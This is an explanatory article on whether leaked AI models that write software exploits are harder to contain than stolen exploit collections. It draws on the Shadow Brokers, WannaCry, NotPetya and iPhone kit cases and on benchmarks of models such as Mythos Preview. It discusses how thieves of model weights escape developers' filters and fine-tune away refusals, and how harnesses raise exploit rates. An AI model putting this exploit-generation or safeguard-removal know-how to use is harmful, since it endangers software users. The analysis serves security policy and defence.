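# Whether AI-built offensive cyber capabilities are harder or easier to contain than stolen exploits

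## What does it mean to contain a leaked cyber capability?

An offensive cyber capability is the means to break into, spy on or damage someone else's computer system. Intelligence agencies, militaries, criminal groups and companies that sell surveillance tools all have such capabilities, and some have lost control of them. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the US National Security Agency. Those tools were a fixed set of finished programs, whereas a leaked AI model that can find weaknesses in software and write new attack programs could keep producing more. Whether such a model is harder or easier to contain depends a good deal on how attacks on software lose their effectiveness over time.

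### One flaw, from 2008 to a rebooted server

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs mostly on servers. In November 2008 its developers added a routine that checks the signature on messages arriving at a file server. The routine copied part of each message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. A message that was too long could overwrite neighbouring memory and let its sender run commands on the machine. This flaw was a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could use it.

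Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, found a flaw in FreeBSD that had been there for 17 years. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported it to FreeBSD's maintainers on 19 March 2026, and they acknowledged the report the same day, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*. Carlini had checked the flaw himself but was still uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught".

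Until that report the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability its vendor does not yet know of. (The word also covers an exploit for one.) Definitions vary, which matters when comparing counts. Anthropic uses the one above when it writes that one of its models found thousands of zero-days. Google counts only flaws that somebody maliciously exploited before a public patch existed, as The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* explains. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 for 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year they had seen over the previous four years. Google's number therefore leaves out flaws that nobody exploited and attacks that nobody noticed. Under Google's rule the FreeBSD flaw would count only if an attacker had used it before the fix came out.

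A vulnerability does nothing until someone writes an exploit, which is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to do something, such as run commands on another machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an exploit from a proof of concept, which shows only that a flaw is real and reachable. Turning a proven flaw into an exploit can be hard. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on, which the researchers thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It also describes a web browser exploit that combines four vulnerabilities. That exploit should fail, at least in its original form, once the vendor fixes any one of the four.

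FreeBSD's repair was a small check that the copied data would fit, which the developer markj wrote on 24 March (markj, 2026, *rpcsec_gss*). A colleague committed it to the code on 26 March, and FreeBSD published a security advisory the same day (FreeBSD, 2026). All supported versions contained the flaw, though on the file-server side only machines that had loaded a particular module were open to attack. Those machines had no workaround, so administrators had to install the update and reboot.

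From that day the flaw was an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but still open on machines whose owners have not updated them. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days in one respect, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". According to the timeline in *MAD Bugs*, the vulnerability research company Calif gave Claude the public FreeBSD advisory on 29 March and asked for an exploit. Calif had one about eight hours later, after roughly four hours of work by the model. A person guided the model with some forty prompts, and Calif points out that FreeBSD lacks a defence that makes the same job harder on a modern Linux system, so the eight hours reflect human help and a fairly easy target.

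The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes public and when it reaches users. It lasted only hours for a FreeBSD server whose administrator rebooted on 26 March. For many systems it lasts weeks, months or even years, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Hospitals and public utilities often cannot take machines offline to update them. An exploit for a fixed flaw keeps working on every machine that does not yet have the fix.

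### Models, weights, agents and harnesses

An AI model is a computer program, usually made by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). They are stored as files, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

Breaking into computers involves reading code, running it, seeing it fail and trying again, so a model that only answers questions is of limited use. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. The software that gives the model its tools and runs it is the harness, or scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the harness as everything in the agent that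 is fixed code rather than model output: the standing instructions, the code that carries out the model's requests to open a file or run a program, and the supporting software.

A harness can be simple. The one Carlini and colleagues used gives the model an isolated machine with the program under test and its source code, plus a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files, and a final copy checks their reports. More elaborate harnesses can make a large difference, though. IAPS compares a bare model to a car engine without the rest of the car, and notes that less capable models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones.

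*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes closed models from open-weight models. A closed model's parameters (weights) are private, and users reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. This difference determines which safeguards against misuse can work. A developer who runs the service can monitor use, filter requests, ban users, update the protections and withdraw the model, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. The copy keeps its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people who hold the weights can often remove it easily. One way to do so is fine-tuning, which means training the model further and can also add skills.

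*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of models with downloadable weights: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run them locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. The last four follow from having the files, with or without permission. A developer whose closed weights are stolen therefore has about as little control over the thief's copy as the publisher of an open model has over everyone's copies. Theft does not by itself create broad access, because at first only one thief may have the weights.

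### Three questions about any leak

Containment here means limiting who holds a leaked capability, how long it works and how much harm it does.

**Who holds the capability?** Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an owner may not know that a second copy exists, and a thief may prefer to keep quiet about it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, that a government bent on offence would want to keep a model with such capabilities quiet so that people do not go looking for what it finds. Others can also reach an equal capability without a leak by training their own models, though Buchanan expected the computing power this takes to hold rivals back for a while. With stolen weights, a thief can skip the training but still needs hardware to run the model.

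**How long does it stay useful?** In the same interview, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, described success in cyberspace as a race between attackers getting at a problem and defenders finding it, fixing it and spreading the fix. A single exploit stops working on each machine as that machine is updated. Exploits made with a model age in the same way, but the model's holder can make more, so the model's useful life also depends on its replacement rate, the number of new usable exploits the holder can produce in a given time.

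**What can its owner still do?** This covers anything the state or company that lost the capability can do after the leak, such as warning software vendors or switching off an account. It matters mostly in the first days, and it depends more than the other two on the kind of capability that leaked.

The harm from a leak also depends on the victims' defenses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as dividing a network into segments and keeping offline backups, which limit the damage from a cyberattack whatever tool the attacker used. The report classifies these measures as resilience, and they do not contain the leak itself.

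### Four things that can leak

**Finished exploits** are programs, often with notes and supporting tools. They vary in quality. Cheng and colleagues point out that a reliable exploit is worth much more than one that works some of the time, because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target.

**Access to a model** can leak without its weights leaking, when an intruder uses someone else's account, key or badly protected server. For example, Markovic (2026) reported in October 2026, in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, that attackers had built an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

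The weights are the model itself. A thief who has only the weights still needs hardware, a harness and some idea of what to ask for.

**A whole agent with its harness** saves the thief most of that preparation, since the instructions, tools and checking steps come with it. A harness can also leak without weights. It will then run on another model, perhaps a weaker one, but the leak could still be a serious loss given what IAPS reports about purpose-built systems. If the stolen agent calls a closed model over the internet, the model's developer can cut the connection.

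| What leaks | Who can use it | How long it stays useful | What the owner can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished exploits | Anyone with a copy and the skill to aim it | Until fixes reach the targets | Tell the vendors, who can then fix the flaws |
| Access to a closed model | Whoever has the login or key | Until the owner notices and closes it | Monitor, filter, block accounts, withdraw the model |
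| Weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | As long as the model still finds usable flaws | Search for the same flaws with its own copy and warn vendors; no recall |
| Agent with harness | As for weights, with less skill needed | As for weights, probably at a higher replacement rate | As for weights, or cut the connection if the weights did not leave |

### Why the question became practical in 2026

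Until spring 2026, a stolen AI model would have been a poor substitute for stolen exploits. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which built complete exploits, including one for the FreeBSD flaw, with no human help after the first request. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months, and in August GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, became free to download.

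People draw opposite conclusions from these facts. Some expect a leaked model to be much harder to contain than leaked exploits. Vendors can fix every flaw in a stolen collection, but a model can go on to find others, and nobody can recall its weights once they have leaked. IAPS warns that states with enough computing power could search for flaws on demand in a chosen target's software "rather than stockpiling a static inventory".

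Others expect the loss of any one model or exploit to matter less than it used to. If many parties run capable models, they will often find the same vulnerability independently (called rediscovery, or a collision), and IAPS itself acknowledges that individual zero-days may then lose strategic value. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, as Anthropic argued when it launched Glasswing, so a thief would be looking for flaws in software whose developers had already checked it.

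## How did leaks of fixed exploit collections play out?

Over about eight months, the Shadow Brokers released samples of their exploits, tried to sell the rest and finally gave them away. This delay gave Microsoft time to fix the worst flaws before the exploits became public, and it probably limited the damage more than anything that happened afterwards.

### From samples to a full release

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 with tools for attacking firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet. The group claimed the tools came from the Equation Group, a hacking team with apparent ties to the NSA. Cisco, Juniper and other manufacturers confirmed the tools were real and fixed the flaws, according to Rapid7's *The Shadow Brokers Leaked Exploits Explained*. But anyone could copy the code in the meantime, and CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers leak NSA-linked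 Microsoft hacking tools* reports that unrelated hackers began using it.

For the rest, the group wanted a million bitcoins, and later 10,000, which was then about $8 million. In January 2017 it showed file names and screenshots of Windows tools, with prices. A few days later it released 61 files and a farewell message. Antivirus databases had a record of only one of the files. Most experts thought the files were out of date, and Matt Suiche, the founder of the security company Comae Technologies, told CyberScoop that the group "only has old dirt", but it had much better material.

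One of the unreleased tools was EternalBlue, which attacks the Windows service that shares files over a network. It gives an attacker control of a machine without its user clicking on anything. The NSA had used it for more than five years, and one employee said that using it "was like fishing with dynamite", according to a summary of Washington Post reporting published by SANS, a security training organisation. Nobody else seems to have reported the flaw to Microsoft during that time. The NSA reported it only when it learned of the theft, because it feared that somebody would use the tool in a large attack, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

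At the time, outsiders could see only that the timing of Microsoft's patches was odd. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reported that the Shadow Brokers revealed their holdings in January, Microsoft skipped its monthly security update in February, and in March it fixed several flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. One researcher guessed that Microsoft had quietly bought the exploits. The head of Zerodium, a company that buys vulnerabilities, thought the Shadow Brokers might have tipped Microsoft off.

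The most important of those fixes, MS17-010, came out on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers, who had never been paid the price they asked, released the Windows exploits for anyone to use.

### Twelve Windows exploits and their ages

The release was a working toolkit that included Fuzzbunch, a program for launching the exploits, and tools for use after a break-in. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) also describes scanners that detect which flaws a target has, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor for returning to a machine and running more code on it. Attackers with these files therefore needed much less skill than an attack normally takes.

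Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), posted on the day of the release, lists twelve Windows exploits. Nine used flaws that Microsoft had already addressed, and the other three did not work on any Windows version it still supported.

| When Microsoft dealt with the flaw | Exploits |
| --- | --- |
| Before Windows Vista came out | ErraticGopher |
| 2008 (MS08-067) | EclipsedWing |
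| 2009 (MS09-050) | EducatedScholar |
| 2010 (MS10-061) | EmeraldThread |
| 2014 (MS14-068) | EskimoRoll |
| 14 March 2017 (MS17-010) | EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy |
| 13 June 2017, for old versions only | EnglishmanDentist, EsteemAudit, ExplodingCan |

By the time of the 2017 release, none of the exploits was a zero-day on a supported, updated system, although some early accounts, such as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft patches Windows vulnerabilities exposed in latest Shadow Brokers release* (2017), described the set as including zero-days. Several had been zero-days earlier. The security company Praetorian's *Shadow Brokers After Action Report* dates the toolset to 2013. If that is right, at least five of the twelve, the four "Eternal" exploits and EskimoRoll, used flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed when the NSA put the set together. Microsoft fixed EskimoRoll's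 flaw in 2014, long before the public knew of any theft. Microsoft had fixed EclipsedWing's flaw in 2008, so somebody evidently still thought that exploit worth keeping five years later.

The date also explains why the exploits, which covered Windows XP to Windows 8, did not work against Windows 10, which came out in 2015. Microsoft gave the technical reasons in *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (June 2017). The released version of EternalBlue was for Windows 7 and ran its code from an area of memory where newer versions of Windows do not allow code to run. Other protections in Windows 10 blocked the general technique, whichever flaw an attacker started from.

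Some newer machines were still at risk. Microsoft conceded that attackers could adapt EternalBlue's technique to early versions of Windows 10 that lacked the later protections, and Praetorian warned that versions it labeled "not directly affected" might still be vulnerable. The tools did not work on those machines as released, but a skilled person could extend the tools to attack them.

### Four weeks to WannaCry

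Check Point, whose software inspects network traffic for known attacks, recorded the first large wave of attacks using the tools on 21 April, a week after their release. More than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries had DoublePulsar on them before WannaCry appeared, and it is not known whether one attacker or several installed it.

WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, struck on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It spread from machine to machine by itself, using an adapted version of EternalBlue. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* says the attack began in Britain and Spain and quickly spread worldwide. International Business Times reported that it hit more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported that it reached at least 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations. The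 US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak by accident. Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a meaningless web address and shut itself down if the address answered. Hutchins noticed the address that same day, found that nobody owned it and registered it for about ten dollars. After that, that version did no further harm on machines that could reach the address. Defenders cannot count on this happening again, because it worked only through a feature that WannaCry's creators had put in.

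Detection helped more dependably. Once the tools were public, security companies could study them and write signatures, which are patterns that identify an attack in files or network traffic. Check Point had published rules for the underlying flaws in March, alongside Microsoft's fix, and says they protected its customers from WannaCry. The company is describing its own product, but its reasoning is sound, because an attacker who reuses a published exploit unchanged sends traffic that every defender can learn to recognise. On 27 April, Check Point added rules for the leaked tools themselves. The leak also made the NSA's past operations somewhat less secret. A former US intelligence official told CyberScoop that the January files would help analysts trace old break-ins to the Equation Group.

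### Why the harm went on after the fix

A few days after the release, Rapid7 wrote that the situation was "not as dire as it originally seemed", since patches existed for all of the vulnerabilities. It also warned that criminals would soon use the tools more widely. Both statements were reasonable, and WannaCry followed within weeks.

The fix for EternalBlue's flaw was 59 days old when WannaCry struck. Nearly all of the 300,000 or so victims must have lacked it, far more than the thousands of vulnerable computers that Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported. Some owners were slow to install the fix. Others ran Windows XP or another version that Microsoft no longer updated, so the March fix was not available to them. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a US government alert of 15 April, had singled out such software as particularly at risk. Microsoft released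 an emergency update for XP and other unsupported versions on the day of the attack, and in June it dealt with the three remaining exploits on the list. Rapid7 pointed out that many organisations cannot just replace old systems.

Attackers kept using the leaked tools. On 18 May researchers found EternalRocks, which combined several of them in a single program. NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers had hidden it in an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program common among companies doing business in Ukraine. It spread within company networks using EternalBlue, EternalRomance and passwords collected from infected machines. The passwords let it into computers that already had the fix, so a company that had updated nearly everything could still lose most of its network. Victims had no practical way to recover their files, even by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000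 PCs. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion and, together with the British government, blamed the Russian military.

In August 2018, seventeen months after the fix, a WannaCry variant halted production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine to the network without scanning it.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws instead of reporting them, and compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". The comparison is a little off, because the NSA could almost disarm EternalBlue by telling Microsoft how it worked, which the military cannot do with a stolen missile. Telling Microsoft meant losing a tool that had produced a great deal of intelligence, so any agency in this position has a reason to wait until it is sure of the theft. If the Shadow Brokers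 had published the Windows exploits in August 2016, Microsoft's MS17-010 patch would not have existed, and WannaCry might have spread while hundreds of millions of machines had no fix available.

### Eight exploits sold in secret

Unlike the Shadow Brokers, most thieves do not want attention. Peter Williams, an Australian general manager at a US defence contractor, used his access to its secure network to steal at least eight components of cyber exploits between 2022 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. SecurityWeek identifies the contractor as probably Trenchant, a division of L3Harris. The contractor had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies.

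His buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly resells exploits to clients including the Russian government. The State Department says the broker paid $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes contracts that also provided for periodic payments for follow-on support. Such continuing help from an insider may let a buyer keep a stolen exploit working after an update that would otherwise have broken it.

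Operation Zero then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury, as quoted by MeriTalk. Prosecutors said that foreign hackers had "likely used" them against many victims, but gave no number. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US government announced sanctions against the broker the same day.

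Prison and sanctions may deter the next seller, but an exploit that a buyer already has keeps working until the vendor fixes the flaw. Neither Justice Department announcement names the affected products or mentions a warning to their makers, though officials may well have warned them privately. The thefts went on for about three years, and SecurityWeek describes the eight tools as zero-days, which prompt updating does not protect against.

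### An iPhone kit with three known users

Outsiders usually have difficulty tracing a stolen or resold tool. The iPhone exploit kit Coruna is a partial exception, because Google's analysts came across it three times in one year.

Coruna is an iPhone exploit kit whose 23 exploits form five chains, each of which can give an attacker control of a phone that opens a web page. It works on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how the kit changed hands. In February 2025, Google's analysts captured part of a chain that a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using against selected targets. That summer they found the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group served it only to certain visitors. At the end of the year they found it on a very large number of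 fake Chinese finance sites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location. The group behind these sites wanted money, and its version of the kit searched phones for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the comments in its code looked AI-written.

Google calls the kit's route between these users "unclear" and suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The kit's origin is also uncertain. The Russian security company Kaspersky concluded in *Coruna* that the kit is an updated version of the framework behind Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it had discovered on its own office network. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the mobile security company iVerify saw similarities to tools by hackers affiliated with the US government. Neither finding shows who lost control of the kit, or when.

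Kaspersky's analysis shows how the kit grew while its makers were still developing it. One of its exploits for the kernel, the core of the operating system, was an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation. Four others were new to Kaspersky, and the makers had written two of those after that campaign came to light. The makers had thus replaced some exploits that Apple's fixes had disabled. The code checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple chips from late 2023, so the copy that later spread probably dates from about then, and the people using it in 2025 were not getting new exploits. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed all of the kit's vulnerabilities by the time Google saw Coruna in use. Apple had fixed the flaw used in the first chain Google captured more than a year earlier, in January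 2024, and criminals still found the kit worth using almost two years after that fix.

DarkSword, a newer kit, reached criminals much faster. It chains six vulnerabilities and works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Since November 2025, Google had seen it used by a Turkish surveillance vendor's customers, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, and another group that targeted Saudi Arabia. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *An Instagram ad was all it took*. Antipov (2026) reported in Russian, in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, that seven or eight independent groups were using the code by August. Some of these groups probably could not have built a similar kit themselves.

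The scale is hard to measure. iVerify found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 scans that consumers ran on their iPhones, but the rate among all iPhones could be lower because people who scan their phones may have a reason to worry. *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) attributes three quarters of iPhone spyware infections to ordinary criminals. DeadTag, an operation that sells web traffic to such criminals, had its code on thousands of websites with a combined 135 million visits a month, though the researchers who documented it did not say how many phones were infected.

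### Reaching the phones that remain

When a set of exploits doesn't change, defenders can work from a list. Google's table of Coruna's exploits gives the iOS release that fixed each of 18 of them and has a question mark for the other five, which all bypass the same iPhone memory protection. Those five matter less because an attack chain fails if any exploit in it fails, and the flaws that first let an attacker into the browser all have fixes. Apple also sent several of the fixes to older versions of iOS, so owners did not always need the newest one. Google says the kit does not work on the latest version.

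Once somebody copies such a kit, the number of exposed phones falls, and it can grow again only if somebody writes another exploit. Criminals have been trying to do that. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an advertising operation that used more than 480 domains between May and November 2026 to attack people who tapped on its ads. Its software checks the phone's iOS version and picks one of four kits, including Coruna and DarkSword. According to a comment in the code, a newer kit called SilkPath "fills post-Coruna gap", meaning the iOS versions that Coruna cannot attack. GhostWave, also newer, is for phones that already have the fixes against DarkSword. Key files for both newer kits were missing from the code that the operators left exposed, so it is not clear how well either works.

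Defenders have also tried to keep the kits from reaching phones. Google added the malicious sites to the warning list that web browsers check, and it worked with Ukraine's cyber emergency team to clean up the hacked ones. Coruna stops by itself if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that tightens security. These measures are cheap and quick, but attackers can register new sites, and MoldyRoost's 480 domains served kits that Google had already exposed.

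Owners who do not update their phones remain exposed. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix three of the flaws that Coruna uses, but it cannot order the public to update. WhatsApp can put more pressure on its users. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would log out users whose phones showed signs of compromise and let them back in only after an update. Over the following weeks it would also require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). Telegram had warned its users a few days earlier. Neither company named the malware. The Hacker News inferred the connection to Coruna and DarkSword, which the affected versions make plausible. People who have ignored a security update for a year may pay more attention when they lose access to their messages. Owners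 whose phones cannot run a secure version of iOS would presumably have to buy another phone or give up WhatsApp.

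## What can a stolen model do that a stolen set of exploits cannot?

After Apple fixed the flaws behind Coruna, the criminals using the kit needed someone to write new exploits. A group with a capable AI model might have been able to use the model instead, because fixing a flaw disables an exploit without removing the model's ability to write another. How useful that ability is depends on how often the model succeeds, which researchers have measured in some detail since the spring of 2026.

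### The steps from code to exploit

A model that writes an exploit starts by reading code to find a place where the program relies on something it should not, such as the length of a message in the FreeBSD case. It then has to show that an outsider can reach that code and make the program misbehave. The first sign of success is usually a crash, which is of little use to an attacker. The difficult part is turning the crash into control over the program's memory, getting past the defences of a modern system and making the machine run the attacker's own commands.

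An attacker often needs more than one flaw. A browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off area, so an attacker who controls the page needs another flaw to get out. That is why Mythos Preview's browser exploit combined four flaws.

Exploits also depend on the version of the software they target. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a change of version or settings can alter the Linux kernel so much that an attacker needs a different approach for each build. Adapting EternalBlue to newer versions of Windows took a skilled person, whereas a model could do this kind of work whenever its holder asked. Adapting an exploit should be easier than writing one from scratch, although the main benchmarks do not test it directly.

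In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), security researcher Sean Heelan considered whether attackers could turn exploit writing into an industrial process. He wrote that an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and have a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit writing fits both conditions very well, because the agent can run the target program on its own machine as often as it needs to, and an exploit either gives it control or does not. If the model is good enough to learn from its failures, spending more on computing lets it try more approaches. Heelan thought Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had reached that level, but wondered how they would do on something as large as Firefox or V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge.

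### Tests on known flaws

In May, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 V8 flaws that Google had already fixed. For each flaw, it gave a model the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, and asked for an exploit that worked with V8's normal defences on. A model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt (a turn is one round of thinking plus one action). *ExploitBench* scored progress through 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to running commands of the attacker's choice. A program checked each step, so the score did not depend on the model's own report.

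The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code, and all of them could crash V8 with some of the flaws, but none managed to run its own commands in the main test. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it used OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws, or 21 if runs with extra prompts, such as telling it to carry on when it stopped early, are included, according to Cheng and colleagues. In joint tests with AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that by July the most capable closed models averaged 20.

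Some of the exploits were also good. The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

An average Mythos Preview run cost $204, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

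ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but no patch, and it has two hours. To succeed, it must use that flaw to read a secret that only unauthorised code can reach. Wang and colleagues first ran the models with some standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful cases with those defences on.

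| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but 45 exploits that work against defended software would still be a larger collection than Coruna's 23, and Mythos Preview had at most two hours for each. With defences off, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws and the other models exploited 15 or fewer.

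Neither benchmark measures the share of all software flaws that a model can exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym with defences on. Part of the difference comes from the patch, extra attempts and looser time limit in ExploitBench. Another part probably comes from the choice of flaws, since ExploitGym includes many crashes that automatic testing tools found, and some of those may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, the systems at issue in the Shadow Brokers and Coruna cases, so its results are of little use for judging how well a stolen model could attack phones.

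In a separate experiment with a limit of six hours per flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, while the stronger model, Mythos Preview, was still adding exploits well after the second hour. Heelan's point about spending therefore seems to hold for models above a certain level of capability, and a richer thief would get more exploits out of the same weights.

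Wang and colleagues had special access with the developers' filters off. When they switched OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 did not get past the early stages of any attempt, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. Stolen weights would not include those filters, so the unfiltered results better indicate what a thief could do.

### Flaws that nobody pointed out

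Both benchmarks give the model a flaw that somebody else has found, so they mainly measure how well it exploits known vulnerabilities (N-days). Someone with a stolen model would also want it to find unknown ones (zero-days), and there is less systematic evidence about how well models do that.

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview reached the secret in 226 cases, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one in its instructions. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. In a few cases it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the rest of the program for another. The software was old, so some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data. Still, fixing a particular flaw may not keep a model out, since it may look for another.

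SCONE-bench is Anthropic's test of whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 thefts reported after the models' training data ended, so memory cannot explain the results, and the models had to find the flaws themselves. Mythos Preview was the only model that exploited all 12. In simulation it took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. However, a smart contract is much less code to read than a browser, and one contract that holds a lot of money can account for a large part of the total.

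Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how more recent models did on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges that require finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of each of these groups. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite.

A strong model may not be necessary if its harness is good enough. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, which automatically improves the harness around a model. Using an open-weight model and 192 graphics processors for a week, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. This is one of the few published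 figures for estimating a replacement rate, although it counts vulnerabilities, not finished exploits.

Riegler and colleagues also cite a test of 89 computer tasks in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of them, depending on the harness. In their own experiment, a very small model found all nine planted weaknesses with a full set of hand-made tools. Without those tools, it could not confirm any of them by crashing the program. Someone who steals only the weights may therefore do much worse than the developer's published results suggest, at least until they build their own harness.

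But a harness cannot make up for every weakness in a model. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained one successful exploit from OpenAI's own harness, while Mythos Preview had 18 with a plain harness. For hard targets such as browsers, losing the weights is probably still worse than losing the harness.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why the replacement rate matters so much. The inputs are invented and do not estimate any real leak.

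Suppose one thief steals 30 exploits with a half-life of six months, meaning that half of those still working become useless in that time. On average, 7.5 still work after a year, and about two after two years.

A second thief steals a model and starts with no exploits, but makes five new ones a month, which become useless at the same rate as the stolen ones. After about four and a half months, the second thief has more working exploits than the first. The collection levels off at about 43, when the thief loses five exploits a month as well as gaining five. In general, the long-run number is the number of new exploits per month times their half-life in months, divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which here is 5 × 6 / 0.69.

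Now suppose that defenders get better at updating and the half-life falls to three months.

| Months after the theft | 30 stolen exploits, half-life six months | Stolen model, half-life six months | 30 stolen exploits, half-life three months | Stolen model, half-life three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 |
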